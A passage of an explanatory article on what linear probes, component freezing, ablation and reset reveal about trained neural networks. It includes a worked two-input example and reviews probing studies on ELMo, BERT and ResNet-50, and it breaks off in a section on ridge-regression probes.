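# Linear probing and component freezing as tests of what a neural network has learned

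## What do linear probing and component freezing do to a network?

Linear probing and component freezing are methods for finding out what a neural network has learned. A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that an experimenter trains on the internal signals of an already trained network to see what information those signals carry. In component freezing, the experimenter holds one part of the network at fixed values during training, trains everything else, and measures how well the resulting network performs. Researchers apply both methods to image classifiers and language models, and they tend to describe the results in similar words, saying that a layer "has learned" something or "does not need to learn".

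Probing tests what one finished network contains, whereas freezing tests whether learning in one part of a network was necessary to get a working network at all. Their results for the same layer can therefore seem to conflict even when both are correct. A network with two inputs is enough to show this.

### Weights, activations and training

A neural network uses layers to turn an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. In a simple layer, each output number is a weighted sum of the input numbers, and most networks then apply a nonlinear step, such as replacing negative results with zero. The multipliers in these sums are the network's *weights* (often called parameters). The numbers that the layers compute for a given input are *activations*. After training, the weights stay the same from one input to the next, but the activations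 change. A *component* is a named part of the weights, such as one layer.

Training starts from random weights, as Wimmer, Mehnert and Condurache (2023), in *Dimensionality Reduced Training by Pruning and Freezing*, set out in their survey. A loss function measures how far the outputs are from the right ones on a batch of examples. The gradient then gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight grew slightly, and the training procedure moves the weight a small step the other way:

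new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

Training ends after many such steps on many batches, and the final weights are the trained network. The gradient for one weight depends on the current values of the others, so each component affects what the others learn. This dependence is much of the reason freezing experiments are hard to interpret.

### The parts of a transformer

Many of the experiments on language concern transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer works on *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. Its *embeddings* are a table with one vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the vocabulary. From there on, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe it, the network keeps a running vector for each position in the text, the *residual stream*, and every layer adds to it:

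stream after the layer = stream before + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer an *output matrix*, also known as the unembedding, converts the running vector into a score for every possible next token.

Attention is the part that moves information between positions. It consists of several *attention heads* working in parallel, each with its own query, key and value weights. The query weights turn the vector at the current position into a query, and the key and value weights turn the vectors at the current and earlier positions into keys and values. The better a position's key matches the query, the larger its share of attention. The head then sums the values, weighting each by its position's share. The query and key weights therefore determine which positions a token draws on, and the value weights what it copies from them. An *induction head*, for example, finds an earlier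 occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it, so after A B C A B it raises the score of C.

The *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron) in each layer processes each position separately. It expands the position's vector, applies a nonlinear step and shrinks the result back to the original size. Barez and colleagues report that MLPs often retrieve facts, though how far knowledge can be attributed to a particular component is contested.

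### Linear probing

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares its probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. The procedure for one layer is as follows.

1. Take a trained network and leave all its weights as they are.
2. Run labelled inputs through it and store the activations h at the chosen layer.
3. Train a new linear function on the stored activations to predict the label. It has the form g(Wh + b), where W and b are the probe's own weights. For a choice between classes, g is a function that turns scores into probabilities; for a numerical property g does nothing.
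4. Score the probe on inputs that played no part in step 3.

Alain and Bengio blocked the probe's gradients from reaching the network so that training the probe would not change the network it was measuring. They kept the probe linear partly because training this kind of linear classifier is a convex problem, so it can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best solution. A poor score is therefore unlikely to result from a failure in training the probe. A more complex probe loses that guarantee, and it may also compute the property itself from information that the network never used for that purpose.

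In a language model, the experimenter must choose a token position as well as a layer. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a study of how language models represent cause and effect, makes a common choice. It uses the activation at the last token of the prompt, because the model produces its next token from the final layer's vector at that position. The probe takes the vector at the same position, possibly some layers earlier, and is the only part of the experiment trained by gradient steps.

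The property a probe predicts can be unrelated to the network's own task. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the example of a network that classifies the sentiment of a text and a probe that predicts parts of speech from its activations. The network is trained first, on a dataset with sentiment labels, and the probe is trained afterward and separately, on a dataset with grammatical labels. A high score shows that the property is *decodable*, meaning that a probe can recover it from the activations, but not that the network *uses* it, meaning that altering the information inside the network would change the output accordingly. Whether a score counts as high depends on how it compares with other scores, especially that of the same probe on an untrained network.

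### Component freezing

Freezing a component means leaving its weights out of the update step. In the update formula above, this sets the step size for those weights to zero and changes nothing else. Wimmer and colleagues stress that frozen weights are still used to compute the output and, in the backward calculation, the gradients. Layers on both sides of a frozen layer can therefore still learn. Pruning is a special case of freezing in which the weights are set to zero and kept there.

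The experimenter has to choose the values at which to freeze a component's weights. Freezing them at their random initial values tests whether the component had to learn anything. Freezing them at the values from an earlier round of training (*pretraining*) tests whether the component had to change for a new task. This is a weaker test of learning, because the component may already have learned a great deal in pretraining.

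Which weights the frozen component includes is just as important. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, trained several versions of a transformer from scratch. Their Frozen-QK model keeps the query and key weights of every layer at their initial random values while the value weights, MLPs and embeddings learn. Their Frozen-MLP model keeps all three MLP weight matrices in each layer random while attention learns. The "attention freeze" in *What Should We Freeze?* (2026), a study of adapting pretrained models to new tasks, covers much more than the query and key weights. It also fixes the value and output weights of every layer, along with any attention biases and any normalisation applied to queries and keys. Two papers that both report freezing attention may therefore differ in whether the value weights could learn. *What Should We Freeze?*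 also verified that the frozen parameters were identical to the last bit before and after training. This is a sensible precaution because some training software shrinks all weights slightly at every step, even those that receive no gradient.

A component's activations can change during training even when its weights are frozen. In Frozen-QK, the query and key weights stay fixed, but they multiply vectors that come from embeddings and earlier layers, which do learn. Dong and colleagues point out that the attention pattern can therefore change a great deal during training. To prevent this, they built another model, MixiT, which replaces the attention pattern with a fixed random matrix that is the same for every input. This is a form of *clamping*, which means holding activations, and not just weights, at set values throughout training. Clamping is more restrictive than freezing, so a network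 may learn a task with a component frozen but fail to learn it with that component clamped.

### A "frozen probe" that is a bit of both

Descriptions of both methods use the word "frozen", and some experiments mix the two. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) tested whether small language models learn who did what to whom from pretraining alone. They pretrained four transformers on Wikipedia text, the largest with 57 million weights excluding embeddings. Each model then had to find the answer to a question such as "Who took a walk?" within a sentence. In their "frozen linear probe", the transformer layers keep their pretrained weights while a linear reader learns to mark the start and end of the answer, but training also updates the token embeddings.

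The embeddings were left trainable because the question and the sentence are joined by a separator marker that pretraining had never used in that role, and a model with fully fixed embeddings might fail merely because it could not parse the format. Still, the concession is large, since the trainable embedding table in the biggest model has about 23 million numbers, compared with 1,536 multipliers in the linear reader. By the definitions used here, this setup is component freezing at pretrained values, with a linear reader on top.

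With its pretrained layers frozen, the largest model reached an F1 score (a measure of overlap between the predicted and correct answers) of 44.7%. It scored 26.1% when the frozen layers were random and the same parts were trained, and 65.8% when everything was trained. The gap of nearly 19 points between pretrained and random layers is good evidence that pretraining put something useful into those layers. However, the 44.7% does not measure what a probe can read from the unmodified model. Griffiths and Musolesi also ran stricter probes, layer by layer with no change to the embeddings, and these scored between 10 and 26%. They trained those probes on only 500 examples, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. In a further control that trained only the separator's embedding and the reader, the pretrained layers still made a statistically significant contribution in the two largest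 models.

### Ablation and reset

Two other procedures resemble freezing closely enough to cause confusion. Both act on a finished network and involve no training at all.

*Ablation* removes or overwrites something in the network and measures the change in output. In the version that Barez and colleagues describe, the experimenter replaces a component's activations with reference values, such as zero or the component's average over many inputs, while the rest of the computation runs normally. The experimenter can also ablate a single direction in activation space by subtracting from each activation vector the part that lies along that direction. This can remove only what a probe has found and leave the rest in place.

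*Reset* returns one component to the weights it had before training. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) saved each network's initial weights. After training, they restored one layer to its initial weights, left the other layers as trained, and measured the error without further training. They call this re-initialization and distinguish it from re-randomization, which gives the layer newly drawn random weights. The two can have very different effects.

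Reset and freezing at initial values are the easiest to confuse, because both leave the component with its initial values. Under freezing, the other components adapt to those values throughout training, whereas under reset they adapt to the component as it learns, and it returns to its initial values only afterward.

### A two-input network worked by hand

A network small enough to solve by hand shows how much the procedures' results can differ. Its two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are independent, and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The target is x₁, so x₂ is irrelevant to the task. A hidden layer with a two-by-two weight matrix A computes two activations, h = Ax, and the output is their weighted sum, w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂, with no nonlinear step. The error is the average squared difference between the output and x₁, so a network that always outputs zero has an error of 1.

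Suppose that the hidden layer started at

A₀ = [[0.6, 0.8], [−0.8, 0.6]]

and that training ended at

A = [[1, 0], [0, 0.1]], with w = (1, 0).

Each inner bracket holds the weights of one hidden unit. After training, then, h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = 0.1x₂. The output is h₁, which equals x₁, and the error is zero. (The end state is a stipulation that keeps the arithmetic short. Nothing below depends on how training got there.)

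A linear probe on the trained hidden layer can recover x₂ exactly by multiplying h₂ by 10. But the network doesn't use x₂ to produce its output, because the output weight on h₂ is zero. Ablation confirms this. Setting h₂ to zero leaves the output at x₁, while setting h₁ to zero makes the output zero and raises the error to 1.

Many other choices of weights can produce the same result. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) derived a formula covering every combination of weights that solves a task as well as possible in two-layer linear networks like this one. The hidden layer in such a solution can carry irrelevant inputs in almost any form, provided that the output weights ignore or cancel them. Irrelevant inputs disappear from the hidden layer only under extra constraints, such as requiring the sum of the squared weights to be as small as possible. In the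 worked network that sum is 2.01. Changing the 0.1 to zero would lower it to the minimum of 2, and a probe for x₂ would then do no better than guessing.

Braun and colleagues found similar freedom in a nonlinear network. They trained one with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then altered its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 images together formed a picture of two elephants. The network still predicted the same class for every training image.

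Now freeze the hidden layer at A₀ from the start and train only w. The hidden activations are

h₁ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ and h₂ = −0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂.

Both are mixtures, and neither alone can bring the error down to zero. But w = (0.6, −0.8) gives

0.6h₁ − 0.8h₂ = (0.36 + 0.64)x₁ + (0.48 − 0.48)x₂ = x₁.

The error is zero, just as when the whole network learned, so the hidden layer did not need to learn. Gradient training will find this solution because fixing A leaves an ordinary linear regression with a single best answer.

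Resetting the hidden layer appears to give the opposite result. Putting A₀ back into the finished network, whose output weights are (1, 0), changes the output to 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂. The table lists all four possible inputs.

| x₁ (target) | x₂ | Output after reset | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1.4 | 0.16 |
| +1 | −1 | −0.2 | 1.44 |
| −1 | +1 | 0.2 | 1.44 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.4 | 0.16 |

The average error is 0.80. The sign of the output always follows x₂, so it matches the target half the time, no better than chance. The hidden layer holds the same numbers as in the freezing experiment, where the network was perfect. Only w differs. In the freezing experiment it learned to recover x₁ from the mixture, whereas here it was trained with a hidden layer that already supplied x₁. The reset therefore doesn't show that the hidden layer had to learn, and the freezing experiment doesn't show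 that the finished network can do without its trained hidden layer.

A probe on the untrained hidden layer recovers x₁ perfectly, with the reading weights (0.6, −0.8). These are also the output weights from the freezing experiment, because component freezing is the same procedure as probing an untrained network for the target when the frozen part is at the bottom of the network and only a linear output can learn. The procedures differ as soon as anything else can adapt, which is nearly always the case in a deep network. Since this layer has learned nothing, its perfect score also shows why a probe cannot by itself reveal learning. Alain and Bengio saw a milder version of this in an image network, where passing the digits through random, untrained layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

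The favourable result for freezing rested on something easy to overlook, namely that there were as many hidden units as inputs. Repeat the experiment with a single hidden unit, frozen at [0.6, 0.8]. The output is now w(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂), and the error is

(0.6w − 1)² + (0.8w)² = w² − 1.2w + 1.

The error is lowest at w = 0.6, where it is 0.64. Further training cannot reduce it, because the hidden unit mixes x₂ with x₁ and there is no second unit to subtract x₂. If the single unit could learn, it would move to [1, 0] and the error would fall to zero. So the layer must learn if it has one hidden unit but not if it has two, although the task is the same and a trained layer would do it equally well in both cases.

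By the same reasoning, with n independent inputs of this kind and k hidden units frozen at random, normally distributed weights, the lowest achievable error is on average 1 − k/n, as long as k is no larger than n. For 100 inputs, this average is 0.5 with 50 frozen units and zero with 100, whereas one trained unit would always be enough to reach zero error. A freezing result therefore depends on both the component and the spare capacity around it. In real networks, other components can also take over a frozen component's function, which is called compensation.

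The table below sets out the question that each procedure answers, with its result in the two-input network.

| Procedure | What trains | Question it answers | Result in the worked network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Only a new linear reader | Can one recover this property from these activations? | Yes for x₂ in the trained layer, though the output ignores it; yes for x₁ even in the untrained layer |
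| Component freezing at initial weights | Everything except the frozen component | Can the network learn the task if this component does not learn? | Yes with two hidden units (error 0); no with one (error 0.64) |
| Ablation | Nothing | Does the finished network's output depend on this component or direction? | Yes for h₁ (error 1); no for h₂ (error 0) |
| Reset | Nothing | Does the finished network depend on the changes that training made to this component? | Yes (error 0.80) |

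## What does a linear probe's score measure?

The score starts out as a loss. For a property with several classes, the function g in the probe's formula g(Wh + b) is softmax, which exponentiates each class's score and divides it by the total to get a probability p. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the cross-entropy over n labelled examples:

loss = −(1/n) × sum over examples of log₂ p(correct label)

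With logarithms to base 2, the loss is in bits. If a two-class probe gives scores of 2 and 0, the first class gets a probability of 0.88. The loss on that example is 0.18 bits if the first class is correct and 3.07 bits if it isn't. For a numerical property, the usual loss is the squared error.

Most papers instead report accuracy, the share of held-out examples where the correct label got the highest probability. Accuracy is easier to read, but it counts a correct label with a probability of 0.51 the same as one with 0.99.

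### Information and usable information

Alain and Bengio wanted to explain why a network's late layers are much better than raw pixels for classifying images, even though they contain no extra information about the input. Each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before, so it cannot contain any information about the input that the earlier layer lacked. They illustrate this with a photograph of a lion next to the same image file printed as hexadecimal digits. The digits contain at least as much information, but a person can recognize the lion only in the photograph.

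Usable information makes the distinction precise. Choose a family of classifiers, here linear probes, and define

usable information = lowest loss without h − lowest loss with h

where "lowest" means the best that any classifier in the family can do with unlimited data, and a classifier without h can only output the same probabilities every time. If the family includes every possible classifier, this is the ordinary mutual information, which no layer can increase. If it includes only linear probes, a layer can increase it.

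Suppose the label in the worked network is instead whether the two inputs are equal. The inputs determine the label, so they carry one bit of information about it. But neither input alone changes the label's probability, and the linear probe with the lowest loss gives a probability of one half in all four cases, so the usable information is zero. If the network has a hidden unit that multiplies the two inputs, the unit's activation is +1 when they are equal and −1 when they are not. A linear probe can then read the label from that activation, and the usable information is one bit. The hidden unit adds no information about the input, but it computes a product that a linear probe can't compute.

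Alain and Bengio measured this in ResNet-50, an image classifier with 16 residual blocks that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They trained a probe to predict the same classes after every block. The probes misclassified 94% of validation images after the first block, 76% after the seventh, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the last. The error rate rose only at the eighth block, by one percentage point. They found a similarly smooth improvement in another image network, Inception v3. Training applies its loss directly only at the end of the network, so the steady improvement across the earlier blocks is a by-product.

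Some of the rise in accuracy may come from later probes having more inputs. To keep the probes small, the researchers averaged each channel over the whole image, which left 256 numbers per image after the first block and 2,048 after the last. This can't explain the whole rise, because the error still fell from 77% to 51% between the eighth block and the thirteenth, where the number of channels stays at 1,024.

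This work introduced linear probes to computer vision. Two groups studying language independently came up with the same idea in the same year, according to Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). The scores turned out to be harder to interpret in language research, where the probed property usually isn't the network's own task.

### What would the probe have scored anyway?

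A probe's accuracy means little unless we know what it would have scored without the trained network's help. The simplest baseline is to guess the most common class every time. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) reports that the answer is "no" for 78.33% of the items in one standard test of coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. A probe could therefore score 78% on this test without having learned anything about coreference.

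The next comparison is with the same probe trained on the raw input, which in a language model means the embeddings, or "layer 0". If it does equally well there, the property was already readable without the layers above. This comparison is often unfair. For example, Alain and Bengio's probe on the input of ResNet-50 was wrong 99% of the time, but averaging had reduced each image to three numbers, the mean amounts of red, green and blue.

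An untrained network is a more demanding baseline. Its random layers mix information from different positions while preserving much of the input, and a probe can use both. Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, an early language model with two recurrent layers, for the part of speech of each word (45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb). A linear probe scored 97.2% on the first layer, 96.6% on the second, and 96.3% on an untrained recurrent network. The untrained network used ELMo's trained word embeddings, so the comparison concerns only what the layers above them learned. The second layer scored only 0.3 points higher than the untrained network, which suggests that it learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

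### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang thought this conclusion was wrong. Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can tell which word it has been given can score well by memorising a tag for each word. They designed a *control task* to measure how much a probe can memorise. For each word in the vocabulary they drew a tag at random and attached it to every occurrence of that word, so that "run" might count as a preposition wherever it appeared. Nothing about grammar helps with this task. The probe has to identify the word and remember its arbitrary tag, and it can only guess at words that were missing from its training data. They then defined

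selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on control labels

On ELMo's first layer, the linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Adding the hidden layer therefore raised accuracy by 0.1 points on real tags and 21.6 points on random ones. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on real tags by only 0.1 points. The most popular way to restrain probes at the time was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, but it did not help on this task.

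The larger probe also tended to mislabel "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, where the correct tag is singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe picked up signs of a name and signs of a plural separately, then combined them itself.

The same measurement changes the comparison with the untrained network:

| Activations (linear probe) | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
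|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers on trained embeddings | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

A probe on the second layer scores only slightly higher on real tags than a probe on the untrained layer, but it scores 10.5 points lower on random tags. Word identity is apparently less accessible in the second layer, so the probe probably gets its score on real tags from something else, such as a representation of part of speech.

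Every row of the table uses the same probe, yet control accuracy varies by more than 10 points. Control accuracy therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe, although Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks as something that only the probe can learn. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection explicitly, and found that control accuracy fell substantially for all three probing methods it tested when a random model replaced the trained one. The table shows the opposite, perhaps because Hewitt and Liang's untrained network kept trained embeddings. Either way, a selectivity score depends on both the probe's capacity and how accessible word identity is, so it is better to report both accuracies than just their difference.

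*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects that assigning each word a random tag creates a rather trivial task, quite unlike natural language. It proposes altering the activations instead of the labels and measuring how much worse the probe performs. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that, in theory, it matters little which of the two is altered, because the two criteria have very similar errors if both use cross-entropy. The choice between accuracy and cross-entropy matters more. When that paper ranked probes by selectivity in accuracy and again by selectivity in cross-entropy, the rank correlation was only 0.06 to 0.13 across English, French and Spanish.

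### Description length

Description-length probing combines the cross-entropy with a measure of the effort of learning. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) imagine that Alice has both the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice must send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If the activations make the labels easy to predict, the message can be short.

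In their *online code*, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first block of t₁ labels with no help from a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K classes. Alice and Bob then both train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block, and so on until the end:

total bits = t₁ log₂ K + sum over later labels of −log₂ p(correct label)

where each p comes from the probe trained on the earlier blocks.

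Suppose there are 100 labels with two classes, in blocks of 10, 30 and 60. With one set of activations, the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 after the first 10 examples. The total is 10 + 90 × 0.152, or about 24 bits. With another set, the probe is still at 0.5 after 10 examples and reaches 0.9 only after 40. The total is 10 + 30 + 60 × 0.152, or about 49 bits. The final probes are equally good, so accuracy would not distinguish between them, even though the second needed four times as many examples.

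A second version, the *variational code*, treats the probe's weights as a probability distribution and directly adds the number of bits needed to specify it, starting from a distribution that Alice and Bob agreed on beforehand. A complicated probe therefore adds many bits even if it fits the labels well.

Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment with a large probe that has two hidden layers of 1,000 units. On the first layer, it scored 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random ones. That seems a modest difference, but the online code took 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. A code that treats all 45 tags as equally likely would take about 5,100 kilobits. On the embeddings, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but the real tags still had the shorter code (173 kilobits against 302). The variational code gave similar results, and code lengths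 stayed stable across ten probe settings.

However, the two approaches rank ELMo's first and second layers differently. Selectivity is higher on the second layer, but the code for the real tags is shorter on the first, at 96 kilobits against 115. These results don't really contradict each other, because code length measures how easily a probe can learn the tags by any route, including word identity, and selectivity penalises that route. Someone who wants to know which layer "represents" parts of speech has to decide whether learning them through word identity counts.

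### Biases in the test data

These refinements all change the probe or its score, but Ray Choudhury and Kalra found that much of the trouble came from the data. In almost all of the 17 commonly used probing datasets they examined, many test items also appeared in the training data. Looking up these repeated items in the training data would correctly label 97% of the test set for part-of-speech tagging in the Penn Treebank, the corpus used in the ELMo experiments. At the other extreme, it would correctly label about 3% of a test set on relations between nouns.

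They then removed the test items that a lookup could solve and compared trained language models with randomly initialised ones. On a task of dividing sentences into phrases, a linear probe on the trained BERT model (an early transformer from Google) lost 12% of its accuracy, while one on the random version lost 25%. With a hidden layer in the probe, the losses were 10% and 32%. The random model lost more than the trained one on 11 of the 17 datasets, and more than twice as much on 8 of those. So an ordinary linear probe can distinguish trained from random networks quite well when memorisation doesn't help.

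This doesn't hold for every dataset. On two that test whether one word depends grammatically on another, the trained models lost slightly more than the random ones. On four others, the filter removed too few items to change much. The finding is strongest for tasks such as tagging, where the answer depends mostly on the word, and these are also the tasks that made untrained networks look so good.

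### Reading accuracy layer by layer

Researchers usually plot a probe's accuracy against depth. The highest point on the plot can be a badly misleading guide to where the network represents the property being probed. *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment* (Leung, 2026) shows this with two small experiments on Gemma 3 1B, a language model with 26 layers.

The first probe predicted whether an adjective in a fixed template was positive or negative. It scored 100% at layer 0 and at or near 100% at every later layer. Leung had taken the standard precautions: the test adjectives did not appear in the training data, and a probe trained on shuffled labels did far worse. But "glorious" and "wonderful" have similar embeddings, so a probe trained on one works on the other. The flat curve means that sentiment was already readable in the input. It doesn't show where the model processes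 sentiment, if it does so at all.

In the second experiment, Leung added negation, so that "not terrible" counts as positive and "not wonderful" as negative. This is the equal-or-unequal problem from above, put into words. Neither the adjective nor the "not" predicts the label on its own, and no linear probe on the average of the embeddings can solve it. The probe's accuracy began at 50% and went to 59, 64, 56, 73, 88, 97, 98 and 100% over the next eight layers, so here the layers did build something the probe could use. With only 64 test prompts, the dip from 64 to 56% is a difference of about five prompts and probably means nothing.

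The eighth layer scores highest in this curve, but the largest gain over the previous layer comes at the fourth. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022) recommend reading curves by these gains, because the question is usually where information emerges rather than where it peaks. They tried the method on two pairs of grammatical tasks, each with a simpler and a more complex member, and it put only one pair in the expected order. A gain also shows only where a property becomes linearly readable, and the network may compute it in another form at an earlier layer.

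Curves can also fall. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) reported that BERT carries out the steps of traditional language processing in identifiable regions of the network, and other early studies likewise placed word forms in lower layers, grammar in the middle and meaning near the top. Li and Subramani checked part of this picture in *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2026; an earlier version appeared in 2025 as *Echoes of BERT*). They studied 25 models, from BERT to Qwen2.5-7B, which has about 7 billion weights. For each layer, they trained linear and nonlinear classifiers on words in six languages to predict lexical identity, meaning a word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked"), and inflection, such as tense or number.

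Inflection was linearly decodable at every depth. Lexical identity was easy to decode in early layers and steadily harder in later ones. The pattern held across architectures and model sizes. In two model families whose developers had published training snapshots, accuracy on lexical identity also peaked early in training and then slowly declined, while accuracy on inflection stayed high. A reasonable interpretation is that the exact identity of the current word becomes less and less useful for predicting the next one.

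In Li and Subramani's control experiments, selectivity was 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection in most languages and near zero for lexical identity, and they conclude that models store lexical relationships by memorisation. But finding a word's dictionary form is largely a matter of looking it up, which the control task also requires, so selectivity would be low whatever the model had learned. Linear classifiers also beat nonlinear ones on lexical identity by 0.2 to 0.5 in accuracy, which is odd because a nonlinear classifier can closely imitate a linear one. The nonlinear classifiers' lower scores must therefore come from how they were trained, probably because many of the thousands of classes had few examples.

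### What does a low score support?

That last result shows why a low score is harder to interpret than a high one. A high held-out score at least proves that the property is decodable, while a low one may mean that the property is absent or may have a less interesting explanation, of which there are several.

The network may encode the property in a form that a linear probe can't read. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list several cases in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. Some recurrent networks encode a token's position in the length of the activation vector rather than its direction, so the positions form concentric shells. Some transformers place the days of the week around a circle. Whether a linear probe can read the circle depends on what the probe is trained to predict. A linear regression can't map the circle onto the numbers 1 to 7, but a linear classifier can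 still pick out each day, and a linear regression onto the circle's two coordinates would also work.

Sometimes a linear probe scores poorly merely because the experimenter chose the wrong labels. One group trained a transformer on records of Othello games and probed it for the state of the board. Lee and colleagues recount that linear probes reached only 62 to 75% when predicting whether a square held a black or a white piece, but 99% when predicting whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one labelling into the other, but this requires combining two facts, as with negation and adjectives, and a linear probe can't do that.

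The information may also be in another layer or at another token. A probe for lexical identity on the last layer of a modern model would do poorly, although the early layers encode it plainly. The probe may also have had too few training examples, which is a worry with Griffiths and Musolesi's layer-by-layer probes.

Each explanation predicts something different, so further tests can tell them apart:

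| Explanation for a low score | Further test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little probe data | Train on more examples and compare training with held-out scores | The held-out score keeps rising; the training score was much higher |
| Wrong layer or token | Repeat the probe at every layer and position | A high score elsewhere |
| Wrong labels | Relabel the property in terms closer to the network's task | A linear probe succeeds with the new labels |
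| Non-linear coding | Use a small nonlinear probe, with a control task and an untrained baseline | It succeeds on the real labels but not on the control labels or the untrained network |
| Absence | All of the above, plus a probe for a property known to be present | Every probe fails except the last |

The data should come first because it is the easiest to check and affects every other row. The nonlinear probe is the hardest to interpret because, if it succeeds, it may have computed the property itself, as any probe with a hidden layer could for the equal-or-unequal label. The untrained baseline helps but isn't conclusive, since training may have made the property's ingredients easier to read without combining them.

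Even if every probe fails, the result is evidence of absence only for the layers, positions, labels and data that the experimenter tried. Lee and colleagues make the same point about claims of linear representation in general. Still, low scores can be convincing if something else in the experiment shows that the probes ought to have worked. Alain and Bengio built a deliberately bad network with 128 layers and a shortcut that let the signal skip the first half. The network learned to classify handwritten digits, so its final loss did not reveal the problem. Probes found no useful signal in the skipped half, even though the weights were not zero, and the network was in effect half as deep as it looked.

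## Does the network use what the probe finds?

A probe can read parts of speech from BERT's activations, and knowing a word's part of speech would help BERT predict it. BERT may therefore use parts of speech to predict words, but the probe's success doesn't show that it does. The information may go unused, as in the two-input network, where the hidden layer carried x₂ but the output weight on it was zero. Even if the network does use a property, the probe may read it along a different direction in activation space from the one that later layers respond to. Control tasks don't help with either problem, because they test what the probe has learned and not what the network does with the information. To test whether the network uses a property, an experimenter has to intervene inside the network.

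### Erasing a property from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses six linguistic properties when it predicts words. For each property, they trained a linear classifier to predict it from BERT's last-layer activations, then projected out the directions the classifier relied on. They repeated this with new classifiers until none did appreciably better than guessing the most common class. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They then passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

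| Property | Most common class | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 11.4% | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 13.2% | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 31.8% | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named-entity type | 86.1% | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
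| End of a phrase | 58.5% | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The unaltered model predicted 94% of the words correctly, a high score because the words were visible in the input. Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that is decodable but not used. A probe found them far more often than guessing would, yet removing them very slightly improved word prediction. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was only 0.085, although six properties are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

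The result for phrase boundaries applies only to one layer and one way of running the model. When BERT had to predict hidden words, removing information about phrase boundaries from the last layer lowered its accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing it from the middle layers lowered accuracy more. BERT may therefore use this information in earlier layers and only retain it in the last.

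### Why an accurate probe can point the wrong way

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) explain in *Pretty Linear Liars* how a probe can predict a property well and still find the wrong direction. Their argument is about probes that use linear regression to predict a number f. Ordinary least squares minimises only the squared error. Ridge regression, a common form of regularisation, adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared probe weights.

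Subtract the averages from the activations and the target, and describe each activation vector by its coordinates along the principal directions of the data. These coordinates are uncorrelated with one another, so the loss splits into a separate problem for each direction. If z_j is the coordinate of example j along one direction and w is the probe's weight on that direction, the part of the loss that depends on w is

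loss(w) = sum over j of (w z_j − f_j)² + λw²

The derivative is zero when w × (sum of z_j² + λ) = sum of z_j f_j. Dividing both sides by the number of examples n gives

w = covariance / (variance + λ/n)

where the covariance is between the coordinate and the target, and the variance is that of the coordinate.

In a finite sample, even a direction unrelated to the target has a nonzero covariance with it. This covariance is typically about σ_v σ_f / √n, where n is the sample size, σ_v is the standard deviation of the activations along the direction, and σ_f is the standard deviation of the target. Without a penalty, the probe's weight on the direction is this covariance divided by the variance σ_v², or about σ_f / (σ_v √n). The probe therefore puts more weight on an irrelevant direction when the activations vary less along it.

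Suppose there are 8,000 examples and the target has a standard deviation of 1.

| Direction | Standard deviation | Covariance with target | Weight without penalty | Weight with λ/n = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.01 | about 0.0001 | about 1.1 | about 0.0001 |
| Real | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.2 |

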